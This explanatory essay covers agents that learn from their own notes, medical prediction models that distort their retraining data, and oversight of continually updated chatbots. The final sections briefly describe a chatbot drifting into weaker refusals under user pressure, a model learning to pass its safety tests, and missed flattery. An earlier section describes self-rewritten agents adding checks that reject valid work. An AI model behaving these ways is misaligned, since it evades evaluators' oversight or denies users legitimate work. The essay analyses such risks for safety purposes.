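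The tests on already solved tasks guard against a slower loss of skill. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with an agent designed for simple customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the agent's workflow, meaning its prompts and sequence of steps, after it failed on complex tasks. The rewrites kept adding checks. Each check was a sensible response to some failure, but together they began to reject valid actions that took an unusual form.

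The final agent completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. A second agent, whose rewrites had to respect the main goals and constraints of the original workflow, completed 52.8%. These figures compare two finished agents, so they don't show how much either had lost since the start. The second agent also did better on complex tasks, completing 33.4% to the first agent's 23.9%. Limited space can also cause losses. In another experiment by the same researchers, an agent that moved from geometry to number theory gradually overwrote useful geometry skills in its store.

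### Why a false record is harder to notice than a missing one

If an agent never recorded a customer's delivery date, a search for the date finds nothing, and the agent can look elsewhere or admit that it doesn't know. If it recorded the wrong date, the search returns that date, and an agent that checks its answer against its notes will find that they agree.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of missing and false facts in an assistant's notes of conversations that included images. They chose questions the assistant had answered correctly, then either removed the fact needed for each answer from the notes or replaced it with a plausible false value. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same notes without changing any facts.

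| | Fact removed | Fact made false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after the damage | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after reordering only | 3% | 2% |
| Error still present at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that cited the damaged note | 62% | 97% |

False values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, compared with 25 for missing facts. The assistant had chances to correct errors as it merged related notes during the conversation, but four fifths of the false values remained.

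The assistant was also poor at finding these errors afterwards. Unless the researchers told it that an answer was wrong, it noticed no problem in two thirds of the cases with false values. When they told it, it mostly blamed its own reasoning, since the note appeared to support the answer. False values raised failures by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another note or a saved image did.

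These were facts from conversations rather than rules an agent had inferred. A false rule may be even harder to detect, because it can be right in some cases and wrong in others, while a fact can usually be checked against one correct value. The same persistence would also help anyone who deliberately planted a false note.

### Whether a store cleans itself

An agent that answers from its notes and saves its answers can repeat an error in those notes or add enough correct records to outnumber it. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tracked a single fact through 150 rounds to see which happens, in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. The agent's store of notes began with ten records of a figure for an invented company, and in the main experiment nine of them had the same digit wrong. In each round the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure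 and added its answer to the store, never deleting anything.

If a store holds n records, a share f of them false, and the next answer is false with probability c, the expected share of false records afterwards is

(nf + c) / (n + 1)

The expected share of false records rises when c, the chance that the new answer is false, is greater than f, the current share, and falls when c is smaller. With ten records, half of them false, a 70% chance of a false answer raises the expected share to 51.8%, and a 30% chance lowers it to 48.2%. c tends to rise with f, because an agent that reads more false records is more likely to copy them, so whichever kind of record is in the majority tends to increase its share.

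Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half the records false, 39 ended with less than about a third false, and only 8 finished in between. Stronger models were no safer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with mostly false records in all 20 of a separate set of runs. Prior knowledge helped when the researchers used real facts. If every record an agent read was false, it copied the error 71% of the time for the facts that models knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. For a company's private rules and figures, the rate is presumably near the higher of the two.

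Researchers disagree about whether stores lose their errors without outside correction, partly because they study different kinds of store. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with work on stores whose entries an agent can overwrite. Suppose that in such a store, 2% of the true entries become false each round and 8% of the false ones become true. These changes cancel out when 20% of the entries are false, and the store approaches that level wherever it starts. A store that only grows has no such level, because old errors stay and the agent can only outnumber them by adding true entries. Jiang's assistant merged its notes, so it could lose errors as well as keep them. This is consistent with about a fifth of the false values having disappeared.

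Averages can also hide how individual runs turn out. If half the runs end 5% false and half end 95% false, the average is 50%, but no run is close to that. In Chen's main experiment, the average fairly described only about 8% of the runs.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to working agents. Most real systems search for relevant notes instead of drawing them at random, and in one condition, changing how notes were selected shifted the share of mostly false stores by 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that deployed agents can usually overwrite their notes.

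### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the source records | Storage, and longer inputs when the agent rereads them | Errors already present in the records |
| Narrow wording | Fewer tasks benefit from the note | Rules that are wrong even in narrow cases |
| Testing before storage | Dozens of extra attempts per note | Rare failures and later changes |
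| Expiry | Loss of rules that still work | Harm before removal, and rules that return |
| Human review | Staff time | Plausible errors outside a reviewer's knowledge |

Keeping sources seems the most worthwhile measure, provided that the agent goes back to them. Jiang and colleagues had a small model look for the origin of possible errors and, where a note was at fault, rewrite it from the original conversation. With all types of repair together, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. The model fixed 94 wrong answers, but because it didn't know which answers were wrong, it also broke 44 that had been right. Labelling where a record came from achieved less. In Chen's experiments, labels changed the outcome only when they helped show which records were true.

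Narrow wording is easy to write, but it gives up some of the benefit: the calendar rule lost about a quarter of its gain. Testing takes much more work. Tang's procedure uses 40 tasks per note, and running each with and without the note takes up to 80 attempts. Each completed task can produce up to three candidate notes, so learning from one task could take 240 attempts. This may be worthwhile for a rule that thousands of agents will share, but hardly for one user's preference. The procedure also requires tasks that software can check.

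An easier test is to check whether a new note agrees with the existing ones, but this can be worse than no test. Once most of Chen's records were false, such a check accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction, and the stores ended up 99.3% false. Wang and colleagues had mixed results when they asked a stronger model to approve notes. In the shop, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. Adding approved rules to the Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

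Removing notes that give poor results works better than removing old ones. Tang and colleagues withdrew a stored rule once it had failed too often. Rules failed to have their expected effect in 3.1% of later uses with this monitoring and 10.6% without it. Dropping the oldest notes kept the store small but discarded useful rules. Withdrawing a rule doesn't remove the attempts it influenced, so an agent that still learns from those attempts may write the rule again.

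None of these studies measured human review. Even brief checks took NELL's team many hours, and a busy agent could write notes faster than people could review them. Reviewers, like the agent, also have trouble telling a false note from a true one unless they know the subject or can see the source.

Chen's results suggest that review helps most when it happens early. The researchers added the same number of verified true records at different times. When they came first, 20% of the stores ended up mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. A company with only a few hours for review should probably use them in an agent's first days, before the agent has built many attempts on its early mistakes.

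## Medical prediction models that alter the data they learn from

A hospital's prediction model can learn the wrong lesson from entirely accurate records, whereas an agent's notes cause trouble when something in them is false. If the model warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the record correctly shows that the patient did not deteriorate. Retraining on that record makes the model rate the patient's symptoms as less dangerous than they were. The true outcome was usually the best available check in the earlier cases, but here the model has helped to cause it.

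These medical prediction models are much simpler than chatbots. They use figures such as a patient's age, pulse and blood test results to calculate the probability of an event such as death within five days.

### What the records contain after a good warning

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward and 100 of them would deteriorate if nobody intervened. The model flags 80 of those 100, along with 120 patients who would have been fine. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 deteriorations, 40 among flagged patients and 20 among patients the model missed.

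| | If nobody had acted on the warnings | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Share of them the model had flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Risk among the 200 flagged patients | 40% | 20% |
| Risk among the 800 others | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Anyone who checks the model against these records will conclude that it overstates the risk by a factor of two, and may withdraw it. If they retrain it instead, the model will assign half as much risk to the same warning signs. If staff act only on risks above 30%, patients with those signs will no longer trigger an alert, and the 40 whom staff would have saved will deteriorate. The next set of records will show a risk of 40% again, and retraining on them will bring the alert back.

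Although a model's measured accuracy can fall because its use saves lives, it can also rise because its use leads to deaths. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second effect with an invented case. A model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose chance is below 10%, so such patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. Its predictions for them now look perfect, and nobody finds out whether ECMO would have saved some of them.

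### Performative prediction

The general name for this comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while θ is in use. The loss that matters to whoever deploys the model is

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

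The model appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data that people test them on. Ordinary retraining ignores its effect on the data. It takes the records produced under the current model and finds the best fit to them:

next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

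The ward example shows how the two can differ. Suppose staff now respond by degrees instead of at a cutoff, so that a higher predicted risk q for the flagged group leads to more treatment, and the group's actual risk is

r = 0.4 − 0.5q

The original model predicts 40% and the actual risk is 20%, as before. The retrained model predicts 20%, so staff do less and the risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the risk moves to 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 26.7%. At that point the prediction matches the actual risk and retraining changes nothing.

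Under the stable model, 53 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate, compared with 40 under the original. The stable model still does better on the usual checks, because the original seemed to overstate the risk twofold. A model that predicts 32.5% has a lower average squared error than the stable model (0.189 compared with 0.196), because its higher prediction prompts more treatment, which makes bad outcomes rarer and easier to predict. More patients still deteriorate under that model than under the original, so minimising performative risk does not necessarily produce the best outcomes for patients.

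Retraining settles in this example because a change in the prediction moves the actual risk by only half as much. With a sharper response, such as the 30% cutoff, retraining swings back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, repeated retraining reaches a stable model whose loss is nearly the lowest possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that when such conditions don't hold, a stable model can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds the practical objection that a non-optimal model stays in use throughout the retraining.

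### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) was published in final form in the Annals of Internal Medicine as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). In it, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the loop with intensive-care records from New York and Boston. They trained models on real patients' records, then changed some of the later outcomes as if staff had acted on the models' warnings. They set the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome at values from zero to 75%.

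To test retraining, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a mortality prediction model after each one, resetting its alarm threshold every time so that it still caught 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the model's specificity, the share of surviving patients for whom it raises no alarm, was 44% if warnings had no effect but 27% if 5% of correct warnings had saved a patient. The model also ranked patients by risk less accurately when warnings saved patients. Its AUROC, the chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, was 0.74 instead of 0.82.

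Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% when warnings had no effect, 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 41% when half of them did. The first drop is surprisingly large for so few successful warnings. One possible reason is that the simulation also included neglect, which changed up to 1% of survivors without an alarm into deaths. In a hypothetical hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients die, successful warnings at the 5% rate would remove four or five deaths from the records, and neglect would add about four. But the model is allowed to miss only ten deaths in a hundred, and the added deaths look like safe patients, so the alarm threshold has to be lowered to catch enough of them, which causes more false alarms. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect.

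Using one model can also spoil the data for another, including one the hospital hasn't built yet. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths came within 72 hours after acute kidney injury, so warnings that prevent kidney injury also prevent some deaths. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the training data for a later model that predicted death. That model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%. In a third test, two models ran at the same time, and acting on one model's warning could make the other's prediction out of date. When staff acted on three quarters of correct warnings, the share of the kidney model's predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33%.

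### What hospitals have observed

In all these tests the researchers chose how often a warning worked. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often warnings work in practice at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff about patients who may deteriorate on its medical wards. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. An alert will probably change little if staff already expected the deterioration or disagree with the alert, which limits how far the model can distort its own data.

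Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. In the setting closest to what they had observed, an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. Each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. If each retraining lowered AUROC by 1.5%, five would reduce it by about 7%.

This effect is much milder than Vaid's, although warnings worked twice as often as in Vaid's lowest setting. The two simulations used different patients and assumptions, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. The Toronto estimate seems the better guide to ordinary use because it starts from how real staff behaved, but it relies on 100 alerts from one model, and the retraining was hypothetical.

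Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, looked for signs of successful treatment in the records of King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well haemoglobin and age, each on its own, predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin, which falls when a patient is bleeding, did no better than chance, while age did far better. They attribute this to doctors being able to treat bleeding but not age, so that low haemoglobin now seldom leads to death. A model trained on such records may pick out the patients whom doctors can't help. The comparison was deliberately simple, and it doesn't show how much of haemoglobin's poor result came from treatment, since many people with low haemoglobin were never about to die.

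Alerts that change treatment do not always help patients. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients died with the alerts, compared with 8.6% without them. If an alert leads to harmful treatment, the records will make the warning signs look more dangerous than they are, and a model retrained on those records will produce more alerts.

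### Separating the warning from the outcome

A hospital can't correct for a model's influence unless it knows which warnings staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues therefore want every system that delivers predictions to also record which ones staff act on. Hospitals that kept no such record may have to treat every flagged patient's data as suspect. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also called on government agencies to issue guidelines.

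The simplest way to use the record is to leave affected patients out of the next training set, but this also distorts the data. On the invented ward, dropping all 200 flagged patients would leave 800 patients, of whom only 20 deteriorated, and hardly any examples of the warning signs. Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who had not deteriorated, since a warning might have saved them, and this helped in their simulation. But on the ward it would remove 160 patients and leave 40 flagged patients who all deteriorated, so the warning signs would appear to carry a risk of 100%. AUROC would not reveal this error, because it measures only whether the model ranks patients in the right order.

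Developers could instead give the model the treatment as an extra input. In Vaid's simulation, models overfitted to an input of this kind. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that, because doctors treat the sickest patients most, a model that learns only associations may also learn that treatment is a sign of danger. It may then raise its risk estimate for patients whom treatment has made safer.

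Withholding the model's warnings for some randomly chosen patients gives clean data but can harm those patients. If the ward withheld them for a tenth of its patients, staff would not see about 20 of the 200 alerts, and about four people they would have saved would deteriorate. The hospital would have only 20 flagged patients from whom to estimate a risk of 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, and would need many more to judge a small change in the model. Ansari and colleagues also note that withholding warnings becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on them. Before that point, a hospital group can introduce the model on randomly chosen wards, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. Such trials also show whether the warnings help patients, but they are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the end.

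Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened without the warning. Let CE be the change that the model has caused in the overall rate of deterioration. If the model affects patients only through its alerts, Ansari and colleagues show that

true sensitivity = 1 − (missed cases as a share of all patients) / (recorded rate of deterioration − CE)

Sensitivity is the share of would-be deteriorations that the model flags. The ward recorded 60 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, a rate of 0.06, and the model missed 20 of them, a rate of 0.02. It prevented another 40, so CE is −0.04 and the rate without the model would have been 0.10. The formula gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%, which is correct. The records alone gave 67% because they leave out the prevented deteriorations.

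Nobody can observe the 40 prevented cases, so the hospital has to estimate CE from the effect of the treatment and the increase in its use. Suppose the alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment from 10% to 26%, and treatment lowered the risk of those patients by 25 percentage points on average. Then CE is −0.25 × 0.16, or −0.04. In simulations, estimates made this way closely followed the true performance. The main difficulty is estimating the treatment's effect from ordinary records. This requires knowing every important reason why some patients received it and others did not, and no test can confirm that every reason has been included. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, which excludes models that update a patient's risk every hour.

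A hospital can use this correction to check whether a deployed model still works. Developers can apply the same reasoning to a new model by having it predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. In the example, the flagged patients' risk would be 40% without treatment and 15% with it, and the 20% in the records is a mixture of the two. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models in principle, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. These models would also be more useful to doctors, who need to know whether treatment will help as well as who is in danger.

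### Approving a product that will change

Regulators traditionally approve a medical device as a fixed product, and in the United States a company usually needs a new review before it sells a version with significant changes. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. It may make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan still need one.

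The FDA had already accepted a plan of this kind in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Retraining such software is relatively safe from the loop described above, because acting on an image doesn't alter what the image showed. Vaid and colleagues likewise distinguish models that identify a patient's present condition from models that predict what will happen later. A good plan for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would also have to state how the company will handle outcomes that the model's warnings have changed.

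*AEGIS*, a proposed system for controlling such updates under US and European rules, shows what a plan's tests could look like. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, the software ran eleven assessments on the same 4,067 patients. It was set to reject any version with a sensitivity below 65%, and to call for clinical review if sensitivity was below 66% or specificity below 60%. A fixed minimum catches slow declines that Cursor's tests could miss. If the test patients' outcomes predate the model, its warnings can't have contaminated them. But those patients become less typical as treatments and populations change, so the hospital also needs newer cases, which reintroduce the contamination.

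Monitoring after approval is weaker. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) reports that the agency considers its authority to do so limited and lacks the resources to do much more of it. Many failures are never reported to the agency. Price's *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* points out that regular reporting leaves out problems such as worse performance for particular groups of patients. It would be even harder to report that a retrained model had stopped giving a warning, because a patient would deteriorate without an alert and nothing would obviously have malfunctioned.

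Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Their makers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This rule clearly fits the model that denies patients ECMO. It fits the successful warning less well, because a correct warning is not a biased output in the ordinary sense, even though it distorts the next round of training. Article 43, which resembles the American plans, requires no new assessment for changes that the maker specified and documented at the first one, because they don't count as a substantial modification.

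Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### When a general-purpose model keeps learning

An approved heart-ultrasound program does one task, so a plan can list the ways it may change, but no such list exists for a chatbot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current safety testing works only because evaluators test the same model that people use. If experts spend three weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer updates it every night, their report will describe a model that is 21 versions old.

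The change can happen without an attack. In the Initiative's example, a coding assistant refuses to help with something that looks like hacking, and the user objects that it is a legitimate security test. Most people who object are telling the truth, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, including when the user is lying. The model could also get worse at refusing, as with any other skill, while it learns something unrelated.

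The argument is strongest against a model whose weights change with every conversation, and developers don't have to build one that way. They can collect a day's lessons, train a new version and test it before anyone uses it, as Cursor does before its five-hour releases. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but expert investigations take too long. Even a test run on every version can miss a problem it doesn't measure, which is why OpenAI's launch checks missed the flattery. The Initiative adds that a model might learn from the tests how to pass them. Leaving test conversations out of the training data would remove the most direct way for it to learn this.

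Developers could use a limit on the size of changes to decide when to repeat the slow tests. Under the Initiative's proposal, a model that differs too much from the version evaluators examined would need a new evaluation. This limit is hard to set. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, and the model goes from refusing 99% of these to refusing half. The refusal rate across all requests would fall by only about 0.005 percentage points, too little for any sensible limit to catch. The measure would have to give rare, dangerous requests far more weight than they have in ordinary use. The Initiative also suggests checking the parts of the network that produce refusals after each update, but accepts that researchers do not yet have the tools for this.

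Monitoring can reveal problems that developers did not test for before release, especially if they log what each update taught the model. But as with the hospital's warnings, the people being monitored have already reacted to the system. For example, complaints about refusals could fall because the model refuses more sensibly or because it has stopped refusing.

If monitoring finds a fault, the developer can go back to an earlier version that passed its tests. This is probably the most dependable of the safeguards, but it restores only the model's weights. A hospital that withdraws a retrained model still has the records of every patient whose treatment it influenced, and the next model will learn from them unless somebody noted which warnings staff followed.
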